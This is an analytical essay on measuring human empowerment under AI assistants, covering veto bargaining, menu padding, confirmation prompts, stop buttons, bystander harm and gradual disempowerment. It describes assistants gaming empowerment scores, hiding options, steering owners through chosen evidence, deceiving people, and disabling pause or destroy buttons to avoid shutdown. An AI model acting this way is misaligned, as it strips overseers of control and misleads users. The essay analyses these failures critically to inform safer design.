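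In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the status quo. In Oregon, for example, a school district whose budget failed could still raise an amount based on its spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. But an AI assistant often has some control over what happens if the person refuses. It might abandon a half-finished job, or leave the person to do it by hand. If the assistant could make refusing as bad for the owner as an amount $6,000 away from their ideal, the owner would approve the full $10,000.

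A proposer who can make several proposals in a row may do better still. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature that votes on each proposal against whatever the previous votes left in place. If preferences meet a condition that holds when there are many possible policies, the proposer gets their favourite outcome from any starting point. A single owner who looks ahead is better protected than a legislature, because they can keep refusing proposals and so never end up with something worse than the status quo.

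### When the assistant has to guess

The owner also does better if the assistant is unsure what the owner wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know which proposals will pass and can offer a menu instead of a single proposal. The other side picks one item or rejects them all.

Suppose the assistant aims only to maximize average spending, and the owner's ideal is either $4,000 or $1,000. An owner with the lower ideal will accept at most $2,000. If the assistant gives the higher ideal a 60% probability, its best offer is $8,000 alone, which results in average spending of $4,800. At 40%, that offer results in only $3,200, while a menu of $2,000 and $6,000 results in $3,600 because each kind of owner accepts something. The larger option can't exceed $6,000, or the owner who wants $4,000 would choose $2,000 instead.

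That owner therefore gets a better deal when the assistant expects resistance. Kartik and colleagues prove that this also holds for menus that cover a continuous range. The more likely the two sides are to agree, the less choice the proposer offers. A proposer who is more averse to risk offers more. If a veto is likely enough, the proposer's best menu contains everything between the status quo and the proposer's ideal, and the other side often gets exactly what they want.

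In this setting, better prediction of the owner's preferences removes the owner's main protection, even though people usually want assistants that predict well. Once the assistant knows that the owner's ideal is $4,000, it replaces the menu with a single offer of $8,000, and the owner's empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1. Here empowerment correctly falls as the owner's position worsens, but it may not do so once the assistant starts adding options just to raise the score.

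### Padded menus

Suppose the shop's assistant now earns reward for the owner's empowerment as well as for spending. It can offer fifteen budgets, from $7,860 to $8,000 in steps of $10. With refusal, the owner has sixteen possible outcomes, or 4 bits. The owner will choose $7,860 from this padded menu, which is $140 better than before. An honest menu of $0, $4,000 and $8,000 gives only 1.58 bits. To reach 4 bits honestly, the assistant would have to find sixteen budgets that differed in ways the owner cared about.

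Economists who tried to measure freedom of choice ran into the same problem. The counting rule of Pattanaik and Xu (1990) follows from three axioms that look harmless:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The first axiom implies that a menu containing only $4,000 offers the same freedom as one containing only $7,990. The third implies that they still offer the same freedom after we add an $8,000 option to each. But the first menu now offers a real choice, between $4,000 and $8,000, while the options in the second differ by only $10. The axioms don't refer to how similar the options are, so a rule that satisfies them can't take similarity into account.

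Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring freedom by the entropy of the choices people actually make. When every choice works, this is the same as effective empowerment. Applying the measure to the popular vote, the freest American presidential elections were in 1860 and 1912, at 1.87 bits, and the least free was Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964, at 0.98 bits. Suppes acknowledged the objection that a landslide after a serious campaign can be perfectly free. The owner who always approves $8,000 scores zero, which seems about right. But an owner who didn't care about $10 differences and picked at random from the fifteen padded options would score 3.9 bits.

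Amartya Sen objected to counting options because it ignores what they are worth to the person. In Sen's approach, as Foster describes it, the freedoms that matter are freedoms to achieve what people value and have reason to value. For example, someone who wants a $4,000 budget gains almost nothing from fourteen extra budgets near $8,000.

Others kept the idea of variety but stopped treating all options as equally different. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) define the diversity of a set of animal species as the total value of the attributes that at least one of them has. A second species of beetle adds only the attributes the first one lacks. Applied to budgets, the attributes might be "no advertising", "a modest campaign" and "a large campaign", each worth 1. The honest menu then scores 3 and the padded one scores 2.

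### Can a distance between outcomes fix the measure?

There are two simpler repairs. One is to make the outcomes coarser, for example by rounding every budget to the nearest $1,000. The other is to score a menu by how far apart its outcomes are. One such score imagines two independent choices from the menu and takes the average distance between them, under whatever pattern of choice makes that distance largest. The table applies both repairs to five menus, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

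| Menu, including refusal | Empowerment | Empowerment after rounding | Largest average distance | Distance of the owner's choice from their ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 | 4 |
| 0, and fifteen budgets from 7.86 to 8 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 3.86 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 5 | 3 |
| 0, 8, and fourteen budgets from 20 to 150 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 75 | 4 |

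Rounding works against the original padding, but an assistant that knows the rounding rule can space its options $1,000 apart, as in the fourth row. The option the owner wants most adds nothing to the distance score, because the largest average distance comes from choosing only the two extremes. Both repairs fail badly in the last row, where the added options differ greatly from each other but would bankrupt the shop.

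The third menu is the only one that contains what the owner wants, but neither repair ranks it first. Nehring and Puppe's approach could do so if somebody gave the attribute "more than the shop can afford" a value of zero. The ranking would then depend on the weights, and choosing them requires knowing roughly what shop owners care about. A distance can only identify options that are nearly the same, not options that nobody would want.

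Who sets the weights or the rounding matters as much as the choice of repair. If the assistant sets them, it can make trivial differences count. If the developer sets them for everybody, they will be wrong for some people, since a $10 difference that means nothing to the shop could matter to somebody on a very low income. The owner could set them, but would have to identify the differences that matter before seeing the options. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to propose defaults that the owner can change but the assistant can't.

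### How many options are too many

A long menu can hurt people even when somebody might want every option on it. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant that instead maximised individual power, which adds up a person's chances of attaining many possible goals, would limit the number of options when people make mistakes.

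In their model, an assistant offers $k$ options, each of which attains a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so they choose better options more often but not always. The option they want is worth 1 to them and each of the others is worth 0. They therefore pick the right one with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Their individual power is

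$$I = \log_2\!\left(k\,p_k^{\zeta}\right) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2\!\left(e^{\beta} + k - 1\right)$$

where $\zeta$ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. Each extra option increases the first term, because there is one more goal the person could attain. It also increases the term being subtracted, because there is one more way to go wrong. The two effects balance when

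$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best number of options is about 19:

| Options | Empowerment | Chance of getting the wanted one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 69% | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 4.25 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 17% | 1.51 bits |
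| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 2% | −1.36 bits |

Individual power changes little between 10 and 19 options, so a designer who cared about people's frustration would probably choose the shorter list. The best number of options depends on the parameters: it is about 2 at $\beta = 1$ and 147 at $\beta = 5$. As $\zeta$ approaches 1 it grows without limit, because the measure then depends only on the sum of people's chances, which never falls as options are added.

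How the assistant organises the options can matter more than how many there are. Suppose it sorts 100 options into ten categories of ten, and the person makes mistakes at the same rate at each step. Their chance of getting the right option rises from 17% with a flat list to 48%, and their individual power rises from 1.5 to 4.5 bits. This requires categories that people understand. An assistant could steer people away from an option by putting it in the wrong category or hiding it in a long list, and either would leave empowerment unchanged or higher.

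### Confirmations and commitments

People also make mistakes when giving orders. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that will do either A or B and must decide how many times to ask for confirmation first. At each step, the person presses the wrong button with probability $\epsilon$. If $k$ presses in a row agree, counting the original order, the assistant obeys. If they don't, the process starts again. Each press takes one time step, which the person discounts by $\gamma_h$. The person's capability for either goal is then

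$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\left(1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\right)}$$

The numerator is the discounted chance of getting every press right the first time. The denominator accounts for the rounds that start again. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and a 10% mistake rate, capability is 0.89 with no confirmation, peaks at 0.96 with one, and falls slowly to 0.94 with three. If the person makes mistakes 30% of the time, two confirmations are best. At 48%, the best number drops back to one, because somebody who is almost guessing will rarely confirm the same thing several times.

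An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because capacity is calculated as if the person always made the best possible use of the buttons. Asking helps only if the person might notice their mistake the second time. If they always repeat their first answer, it just adds delay. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code became less careful as the prompts accumulated, which suggests that the assumption of independent mistakes is optimistic when requests are frequent.

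Heitzig and Potham also argue that the assistant will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. But their model assumes this obedience. The assistant has to choose a finite number of confirmations and then commits to acting on the result, and its objective counts only the person's present power. An assistant that looked further ahead, without that commitment, might keep asking for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

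Commitments are valuable in their own right under individual power. Suppose a machine has two unlabelled buttons, and the assistant will do A if a person presses the left one and B if they press the right one. The person doesn't know this and has to guess, so they have a 50% chance of attaining either goal. With $\zeta = 2$, their individual power is −1 bit. If the assistant commits to the rule in advance and tells them, their individual power rises to 1 bit. Their empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

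Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant maximising individual power would never do worse by binding itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. They assume that the person is perfectly rational, believes any commitment the assistant makes, and has no goals about whether it makes one. They also assume the commitment is binding, which nobody can take for granted with a present-day AI system.

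Full policies are too complicated to explain, so Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that offers a few labelled buttons, each committing it to one way of behaving. To choose what the buttons do, it could:

1. Pick a few goals from the list at random and start a group with each.
2. Work out the policy that best serves each group.
3. Move every goal on the list to the group whose policy serves it best.
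4. Repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

This is a sensible way to write a short menu for someone whose goal is unknown, but the list of goals determines which buttons exist. If the list contains a hundred variations on buying things and only one on cancelling an order, the person may not get a cancel button.

### Pause and destroy buttons

The most important option an AI system could withhold is the option to stop it. Heitzig and Potham study a system that can enable or disable two buttons. The pause button stops the system until somebody presses it again, and the destroy button stops the system permanently. The person has $y$ bits of individual power while the system is running and only $x$ bits without its help. A working pause button adds 1 bit, and a working destroy button adds another.

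The model assumes that the person pauses the system with probability $p$ whenever they can, and destroys it with probability $q$. With one person and the simplest choice of parameters, the system tries to minimise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, 2^{-I_h(s_t)}$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the system's discount factor and $I_h(s_t)$ is the person's power at time $t$. This gives great weight to bad moments. If the person's power drops by 10 bits, one such moment counts as much as 1,024 ordinary ones.

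Write $d = y - x$ for the power the person loses when the system stops. Solving the model gives the conditions under which the system leaves each button working:

$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma_r(2^{d}-1)} \;\;\text{for pause}, \qquad q < \frac{1-\gamma_r}{\gamma_r(2^{d+2}-2)} \;\;\text{for destroy}$$

The second condition is for a person who never pauses the system. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the limits are:

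| Power lost when the system stops | Pause stays enabled if its chance of use per step is below | Destroy stays enabled if its chance of use per step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | No limit | 0.17% |
| 2 bits | 34% | 0.07% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

Heitzig and Potham's appendix gives a much higher limit for pausing in the 10-bit case, about 1 in 11. Its calculation raises the number of bits to a negative power, but the paper's objective raises 2 to minus the number of bits. Using the objective reduces the limit to about 1 in 1,000. Their general conclusion, that the system usually disables the destroy button and often allows pausing, still holds when people depend on the system only a little, but when they depend on it heavily, it allows pausing only if they almost never pause it.

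This result can be read favourably. If a system runs a hospital's equipment, accidentally pressing its destroy button could be disastrous, which is why engineers put covers on such buttons. A pause button gives people most of the benefit because they can still stop the system and think. Heitzig and Potham point out that the system resists being stopped only when this increases human power as measured by its objective, so they consider it unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable.

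The less favourable reading seems stronger. People want a stop button mainly in case the system is faulty or has a wrong model of the world, but the system uses that same model to decide whether the button works. The calculation includes no state in which the system is harming anyone, and it treats the chance of a press as fixed, as if people pressed the button for no reason. A system that overestimated how much people needed it would disable the button just when they ought to use it.

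Disabling the buttons also removes a reason to keep people capable of managing without the system. If nobody can stop it, people never end up with only $x$ bits, so the objective doesn't penalise letting $x$ fall. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted and start minimising human power. That would give it a reason to limit people's dependence on it. It could also make the destroy button worth keeping, depending on the probability the designers choose.

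A simpler approach is to take the buttons out of the system's control and let it maximise human power only in ways that leave them working. This gives up some expected human power according to the system's own calculation, but the buttons are there in case that calculation is wrong.

### Hidden options and changed minds

Foster describes a graduate called Jill, who becomes a teacher, and distinguishes three ways other people might have interfered with her choice. Society might have removed engineering from her options because it considered the job unsuitable for women. A local chieftain might have put pressure on her preferences. Or an official might have made the choice for her. The interference matters even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

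Empowerment falls to zero if somebody else makes the choice, and it usually falls if somebody removes an option, but hiding an option doesn't reduce it. Suppose the advertising assistant offers $8,000 on the main screen and allows $4,000 only through a settings page that the owner has never found. The owner's capacity is still 1.58 bits, the same as if all three outcomes were in plain view. Individual power can account for what people know, provided the model of their behaviour correctly predicts which pages they will find.

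Assistants might also withhold options for a person's own good. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system maximising long-term human power would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it predicted that they most probably wouldn't use them. Like the assistant that barred the way to the monastery, it would offer the option most readily to people who were unlikely to take it. Most people would accept this restriction for some dangerous things but object to it for others, such as mountaineering equipment.

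Empowerment is least informative about influence on what people want. If the assistant persuades the owner that the ideal budget is $5,000 instead of $4,000, the owner will accept a budget of up to $10,000, which is the assistant's full target. The owner's empowerment remains 1 bit because they can still veto the proposal.

The assistant can do this without lying. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) study a proposer who can choose what information to produce before the vote. Suppose the shop has an advertising budget, and the owner thinks the right change is equally likely to be an $8,000 increase or a $6,000 cut. The assistant wants to raise the budget by $10,000. The average is a $1,000 increase, so without more information the owner will approve an increase of at most $2,000.

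The assistant could run a test that reveals whether a rise or a cut is right. The owner would then approve the full $10,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $5,000. The assistant could raise that average with a less exact test, which gives an encouraging result every time a rise is right and 27% of the time when a cut is right. After an encouraging result, the owner correctly estimates that the ideal rise is $5,000 on average, and approves $10,000. This happens 64% of the time, for an average of $6,360.

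The owner in this example understands the test and draws the right conclusion from it, but on average gains nothing compared with keeping the present budget. Kim and colleagues show that partial information of this kind helps the proposer when the two sides are likely enough to disagree. Real owners would be in a worse position because few could work out how an AI system had chosen its evidence.

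Under some conditions, an assistant that maximised individual power would have a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham describe several people who would all do better if they cooperated, but who would each stop cooperating if they knew what the others would do. The assistant might therefore leave them with false beliefs about each other. They suggest penalising the assistant for any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what it predicts itself. That would discourage this kind of deception, but not a truthful test chosen for its effect.

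### Gaming the inputs to the score

An assistant can also raise a score without changing anybody's options if it can influence the inputs to the calculation. A list of goals, for example, is as easy to pad as a menu. If the goals are the multiples of $1,000 from $0 to $10,000, the owner's padded menu gives 1 bit of individual power, because $0 and $8,000 are the only goals the owner can attain with it. If somebody adds the menu's other fourteen budgets to the list as separate goals, the menu scores 4 bits again.

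The system can also overestimate people's power if its model of human behaviour is wrong. A person with $\beta = 3$ who faces 1,000 options has a 2% chance of getting the one they want and −1.36 bits of individual power. If the system's model sets $\beta$ to 7, it will calculate a 52% chance and 8.1 bits. The person's real chance is still 2%, but the system now has no reason to offer fewer options. Heitzig and Potham warn about such "wishful thinking", in which training produces inaccurate world models, goal lists or models of people because they raise the value of the objective.

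Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of its goal list. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural fix for it. One safeguard is to train the assistant with a goal list and a human model that it can't alter, and to compare the model's predictions with what people manage to do. For the 1,000-option menu, testing a few dozen people as they look for a particular item would be enough to tell a 2% success rate from a 52% one.

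## Adding up influence over many people

To measure a population's influence, an analyst first has to decide whose actions are the input of the channel. The input could be one person's actions, with everyone else treated as part of the channel, or everyone's actions together. The two choices give very different answers, even for a simple vote.

Suppose 101 people decide yes or no by majority. Together they can bring about either result, so their joint capacity is 1 bit. For a single voter, the other 100 votes are part of the channel. If those 100 people vote by tossing coins, they split 50–50 about 8% of the time, and only then does the remaining vote matter. Voting yes gives "yes" a 54% chance of winning and voting no gives it 46%, so the voter's capacity is

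$$1 - h(0.46) = 0.0046 \text{ bits}$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes/no variable. The 101 individual scores add up to 0.46 bits, less than half of what the group controls. The rest of the group's influence lies in combinations of votes, which no individual score includes. The total is about the same for any large electorate. The chance of a tie shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, and capacity shrinks with the square of that chance, so a million voters would have less than a millionth of a bit each and still 0.46 bits in total.

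The total can also be far too high, because each person's score depends on what the others do:

| How the other 100 people vote | One voter's capacity |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.0046 bits |
| Each votes yes with a probability of 60% | 0.0009 bits |
| They are certain to split 60–40 | 0 bits |
| They are certain to split 50–50 | 1 bit |

In a 51–50 vote, any one of the 51 voters in the majority could have reversed the result by switching sides. If we hold everyone else's vote fixed, each of those 51 people has 1 bit of control, which adds up to 51 bits of control over a result that contains only 1 bit.

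Coordination can also increase people's influence. If ten people agree to vote the same way while the other 91 toss coins, the ten get the result they want 85% of the time. As a bloc they have 0.40 bits of empowerment, almost nine times the sum of their individual scores. An assistant whose voting advice all ten always followed would have the same 0.40 bits.

### When everybody maximises their own

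Shah and colleagues extend the idea of treating other people as noise to groups of agents that move and push one another. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions interfere with that signal. Because the amount of interference depends on how the others act, they let each agent in turn pick the distribution over actions that maximises its own capacity, and repeat this until no agent can gain by changing its distribution alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. The coin-tossing voters are in one, because when everybody else votes at random, a voter also achieves the capacity by voting at random.

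In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each was controlled to maximise its influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum swung upright and held the other down through the tendon. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could get upright together, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When one pendulum was instead controlled to maximise the other's empowerment, the other could get upright even with a motor too weak to do it alone.

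The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. When they followed only this tendency, they all came to fly in one direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily as they aligned. When each agent also steered to maximise control over its own heading, the flock never aligned and split into two streams flying in opposite directions. In a third version, every agent in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The followers lined up with each other, and the leader flew against them.

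These agents have no goals, so the experiments are not evidence about how people would behave. The experiments show that agreement lowers individual empowerment, as it did for the voters who leaned 60% towards yes, so a town where everybody wants the same thing and gets it would score badly. The pattern also depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with an earlier model in which each agent maximised the number of different views it could reach, and the agents formed a single cohesive flock.

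### Bystanders

An assistant that works for one person can also affect people who never asked for its help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The paper calls the manager the user and the others bystanders.

It defines the harm by comparison. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The bystander disempowerment caused by a trained assistant $\pi_A$ is

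$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant in the same place with the same people. If $D_B$ is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander depends on what it is compared with. The experiments compare it with an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves it because the user has no need to go there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

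A theorem in the paper states when disempowerment must occur. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, added up over time with the same discount. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that everything else the assistant does could add to the bystander's empowerment. The bystander is certain to lose if

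$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

If the assistant makes five extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits, and its other actions restore at most 1 bit, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant makes such trade-offs, rather than on how many the layout allows.

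To find out how often assistants do, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, earn a point and get a new goal. The assistant trains either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and counted how many led to disempowerment:

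| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants in the last two rows. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random. That assumption is a lucky feature of one program and doesn't show that maximising a user's empowerment is generally safer for others.

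Most of these rates are less alarming than they look, although the paper describes disempowerment as a general phenomenon. The definition counts any loss, however small, so if an assistant's effect on bystanders were as likely to be good as bad, we would expect a loss in about half of the layouts. Five of the eight rates are close to half, two are well below it, and only the 96% rate is far above it.

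The humans in the grids are also simulated, and they follow fixed route-planning programs. They never learn to avoid the assistant, complain about it or get an assistant of their own. The estimate of empowerment is also crude. The program tries each of the bystander's actions once, then moves everybody, including the assistant, at random for two more steps. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has left the boxes, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

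The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders earned more reward, but users earned less. Somebody also has to choose how much weight each person's empowerment gets, and few people would buy an assistant that gave every passer-by's empowerment as much weight as their own.

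### A score that favours the least powerful

A plain sum has a further problem. It allows an assistant to take away somebody's last remaining choice whenever another person gains slightly more. Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores differently. They start from individual power, $I_h$, which adds up a person's chances of attaining many possible goals, and define the power of a population as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

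where $\xi$ is above zero and sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. At $\xi = 1$, somebody who can attain $k$ goals for certain adds $1/k$ to the sum. A person with one attainable goal adds 1, a person with two adds a half, and a person with a thousand adds almost nothing. A smaller sum means a higher score, so the score depends mostly on the people with the fewest options:

| Power of two people | Plain total | Population score at $\xi = 1$ |
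|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |
| 1 bit and 5 bits | 6 | 0.91 |
| 1 bit and 100 bits | 101 | 1.00 |
| 0 bits and 10 bits | 10 | 0.00 |

The score can never exceed $\xi$ times the power of the least powerful person, whatever the others have.

As with individual power, the formula follows from axioms. One is that adding an all-powerful person to a population should leave the population's score unchanged. Another is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the score, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up the stronger of the two.

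Suppose a person and $k$ others have 1 bit each, so that losing it would leave the person with one attainable goal instead of two. It follows that if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$, no gain to the others, however large, can make up for reducing the person to 0 bits, because the person alone would then add 1 to the sum, at least as much as all $k+1$ people added before. This protects the person's last bit against gains to one other person at $\xi = 1$, and to up to three others at $\xi = 2$.

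### Is that too much aversion to inequality?

Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme. For example, an assistant might have to choose between giving half a bit to one person who has 0 bits and giving 5 more bits to each of nine people who already have 5. At $\xi = 1$ it should help the one person, although the alternative would take each of the nine from 32 attainable goals to 1,024. If that one person has few options because of an illness that nobody can do much about, the assistant might spend most of its effort on tiny improvements for them.

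Heitzig and Potham defend the corollary by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that some things should be up to each person whatever others would gain. But the formula doesn't guarantee such a right, because gains to enough other people can always outweigh one person's loss. At $\xi = 1$, the formula would justify taking away somebody's last choice if two others each went from 1 bit to slightly more than 2. With a million others, a gain of about 0.0000014 bits each would be enough. Preventing that would require a $\xi$ of about 20, and then a person with one bit less than somebody else would count about a million times as much. The same $\xi$ can therefore seem too strict in a family and too lax in a country. A separate rule that nobody may fall below some minimum would express the idea of a right more directly.

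The score also does not penalize one person becoming extremely powerful. It penalizes people having little power, but it rises whenever anybody gains power and others lose none. The long-term version of the objective would count the harm if the assistant predicted that a powerful person would later use their position against others. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's ability to influence each other's power.

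Population size is also a problem. Each additional person adds to the sum, so if the number of people doubles and each has as much power as before, the score falls by 1 bit. If people who die drop out of the sum, the death of someone with few options raises the score. Keeping the dead in the sum with zero power would avoid this, but would require a rule for whom to include. Heitzig and Potham expect such questions to arise in large settings, as they do in welfare economics.

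The most important objection for whole societies concerns voting. The population score depends only on each person's individual power, and one voter among many has little of it. Suppose a coin toss replaces the vote of the 101 people. Each person's chance of getting the result they want falls from 54% to 50%. With $\xi = 1$ and the parameters Heitzig and Potham favour for individual power, the population score falls by 0.22 bits. For a million voters it would fall by 0.002 bits, so elections seem to matter less as the electorate grows. Yet the group as a whole has lost all its control over the result. Heitzig and Potham note in a footnote that one could also score the collective power of groups over collective goals. That would fix the example, but somebody would have to decide which groups to include, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional person.

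They also suggest using population power as a limit instead of a target. An assistant could serve its own user as long as it didn't reduce the power of humans overall in the long run. This seems a better answer to the bystander problem than asking the assistant to serve everybody equally, although it still lets some people lose power if others gain enough.

### Many small transfers

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humans could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover, a process they called gradual disempowerment. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues summarise the argument in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), AI systems displace people from roles in the economy, culture and other systems that run society as they become better at more kinds of work. People are then less able to keep those systems in line with human values. For example, a government that needs its citizens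 as workers, soldiers and clerks has reasons to listen to them, and those reasons weaken if machines can do the work.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US policy institute, describes how thousands or millions of decisions to delegate, each reasonable by itself, can add up to a situation where no human is really deciding anything.

Joint capacity can be a poor warning of this. Suppose a council of 101 people gradually hands its seats to AI systems that all vote the same way, whatever the humans do:

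| Seats held by AI systems | Humans' joint capacity | Humans who must agree to outvote them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | Not applicable |
| 20 | 1 bit | 51 of 81 |
| 40 | 1 bit | 51 of 61 |
| 50 | 1 bit | 51 of 51 |
| 51 | 0 bits | Impossible |

Capacity stays at its maximum until the last moment because it assumes that the humans coordinate perfectly. The measure in the last column gives earlier warning. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measures of this second kind, based on which coalitions can settle a decision, how large the smallest ones are, and how many of their members are human. The extreme case in their model is a single minimal coalition that settles every choice. They also warn about AI systems that control which alternatives reach the humans, a problem that a count of seats alone would miss.

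Neither approach shows whether people could get their influence back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A council that could vote to take its seats back still has such a means, but one that has forgotten how to do the work may not.

### What measuring it would take

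Anyone can work out the channel for the council from its written rules. This isn't possible for most institutions, so measuring capacity for them would require a causal model of how they respond to what people do. Records showing that policies match public opinion would not be enough, just as the umbrella carrier's record did not show control over the rain.

Experiments can show whether the public has any influence, but detecting small effects takes a lot of data. Suppose a researcher who didn't know the voting rule wanted to test whether one of the 101 people had any influence. The researcher would have to set that person's vote by coin toss in about 1,200 separate ballots to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For large joint actions, such as a general strike against an automated economy, no experiment is possible. Natural experiments can help, as when some regions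 automate a service earlier than others for unrelated reasons, but they show only the effects of actions that people took.

People would also have to agree on which outcomes to record. Someone who can build their own software with AI has gained some control, and Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in this way. If the same person has lost influence over the law, a total in bits could still rise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects empowerment as an index of loss for a related reason: a loss in bits does not show what people can still attain by their own standards. It uses empowerment only as a sanity check.

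Moon and Boudreaux write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and the attempts from 2025 and 2026 measure things other than capacity. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, objects that measures of AI use don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may gain or lose control over what they build. The post suggests adding interviews and testing whether human overseers flag the cases they should. RAND is developing "agency audits" for new AI models, and Boudreaux suggests tracking how much time people have to decide, how many tasks a system handles and how often people override AI recommendations, though override rates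 are as ambiguous as the approval rates in Claude Code.

Sharma and colleagues, who have the most data, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with these signs more favourably than average. The study deliberately measures what happens to people rather than what they are able to do, so a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. It also examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether people are losing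 influence over institutions.

A measurement closer to capacity might start with one decision in one institution. Suppose an agency rules on benefit claims, and a lottery decides which claimants may submit extra evidence. If 60% of those who submit it succeed and 40% of the others do, the channel from evidence to result has a capacity of 0.029 bits. If the agency then automates its rulings and the figures become 52% and 48%, the capacity falls to 0.001 bits. With half of the claimants in each group, the overall success rate is 50% both times, so the usual statistics would show no change. The drop could mean that the new system ignores the extra evidence, or that it gets more cases right the first time and leaves less for the evidence to correct. The agency would have to recheck a random sample of its decisions to find out which.
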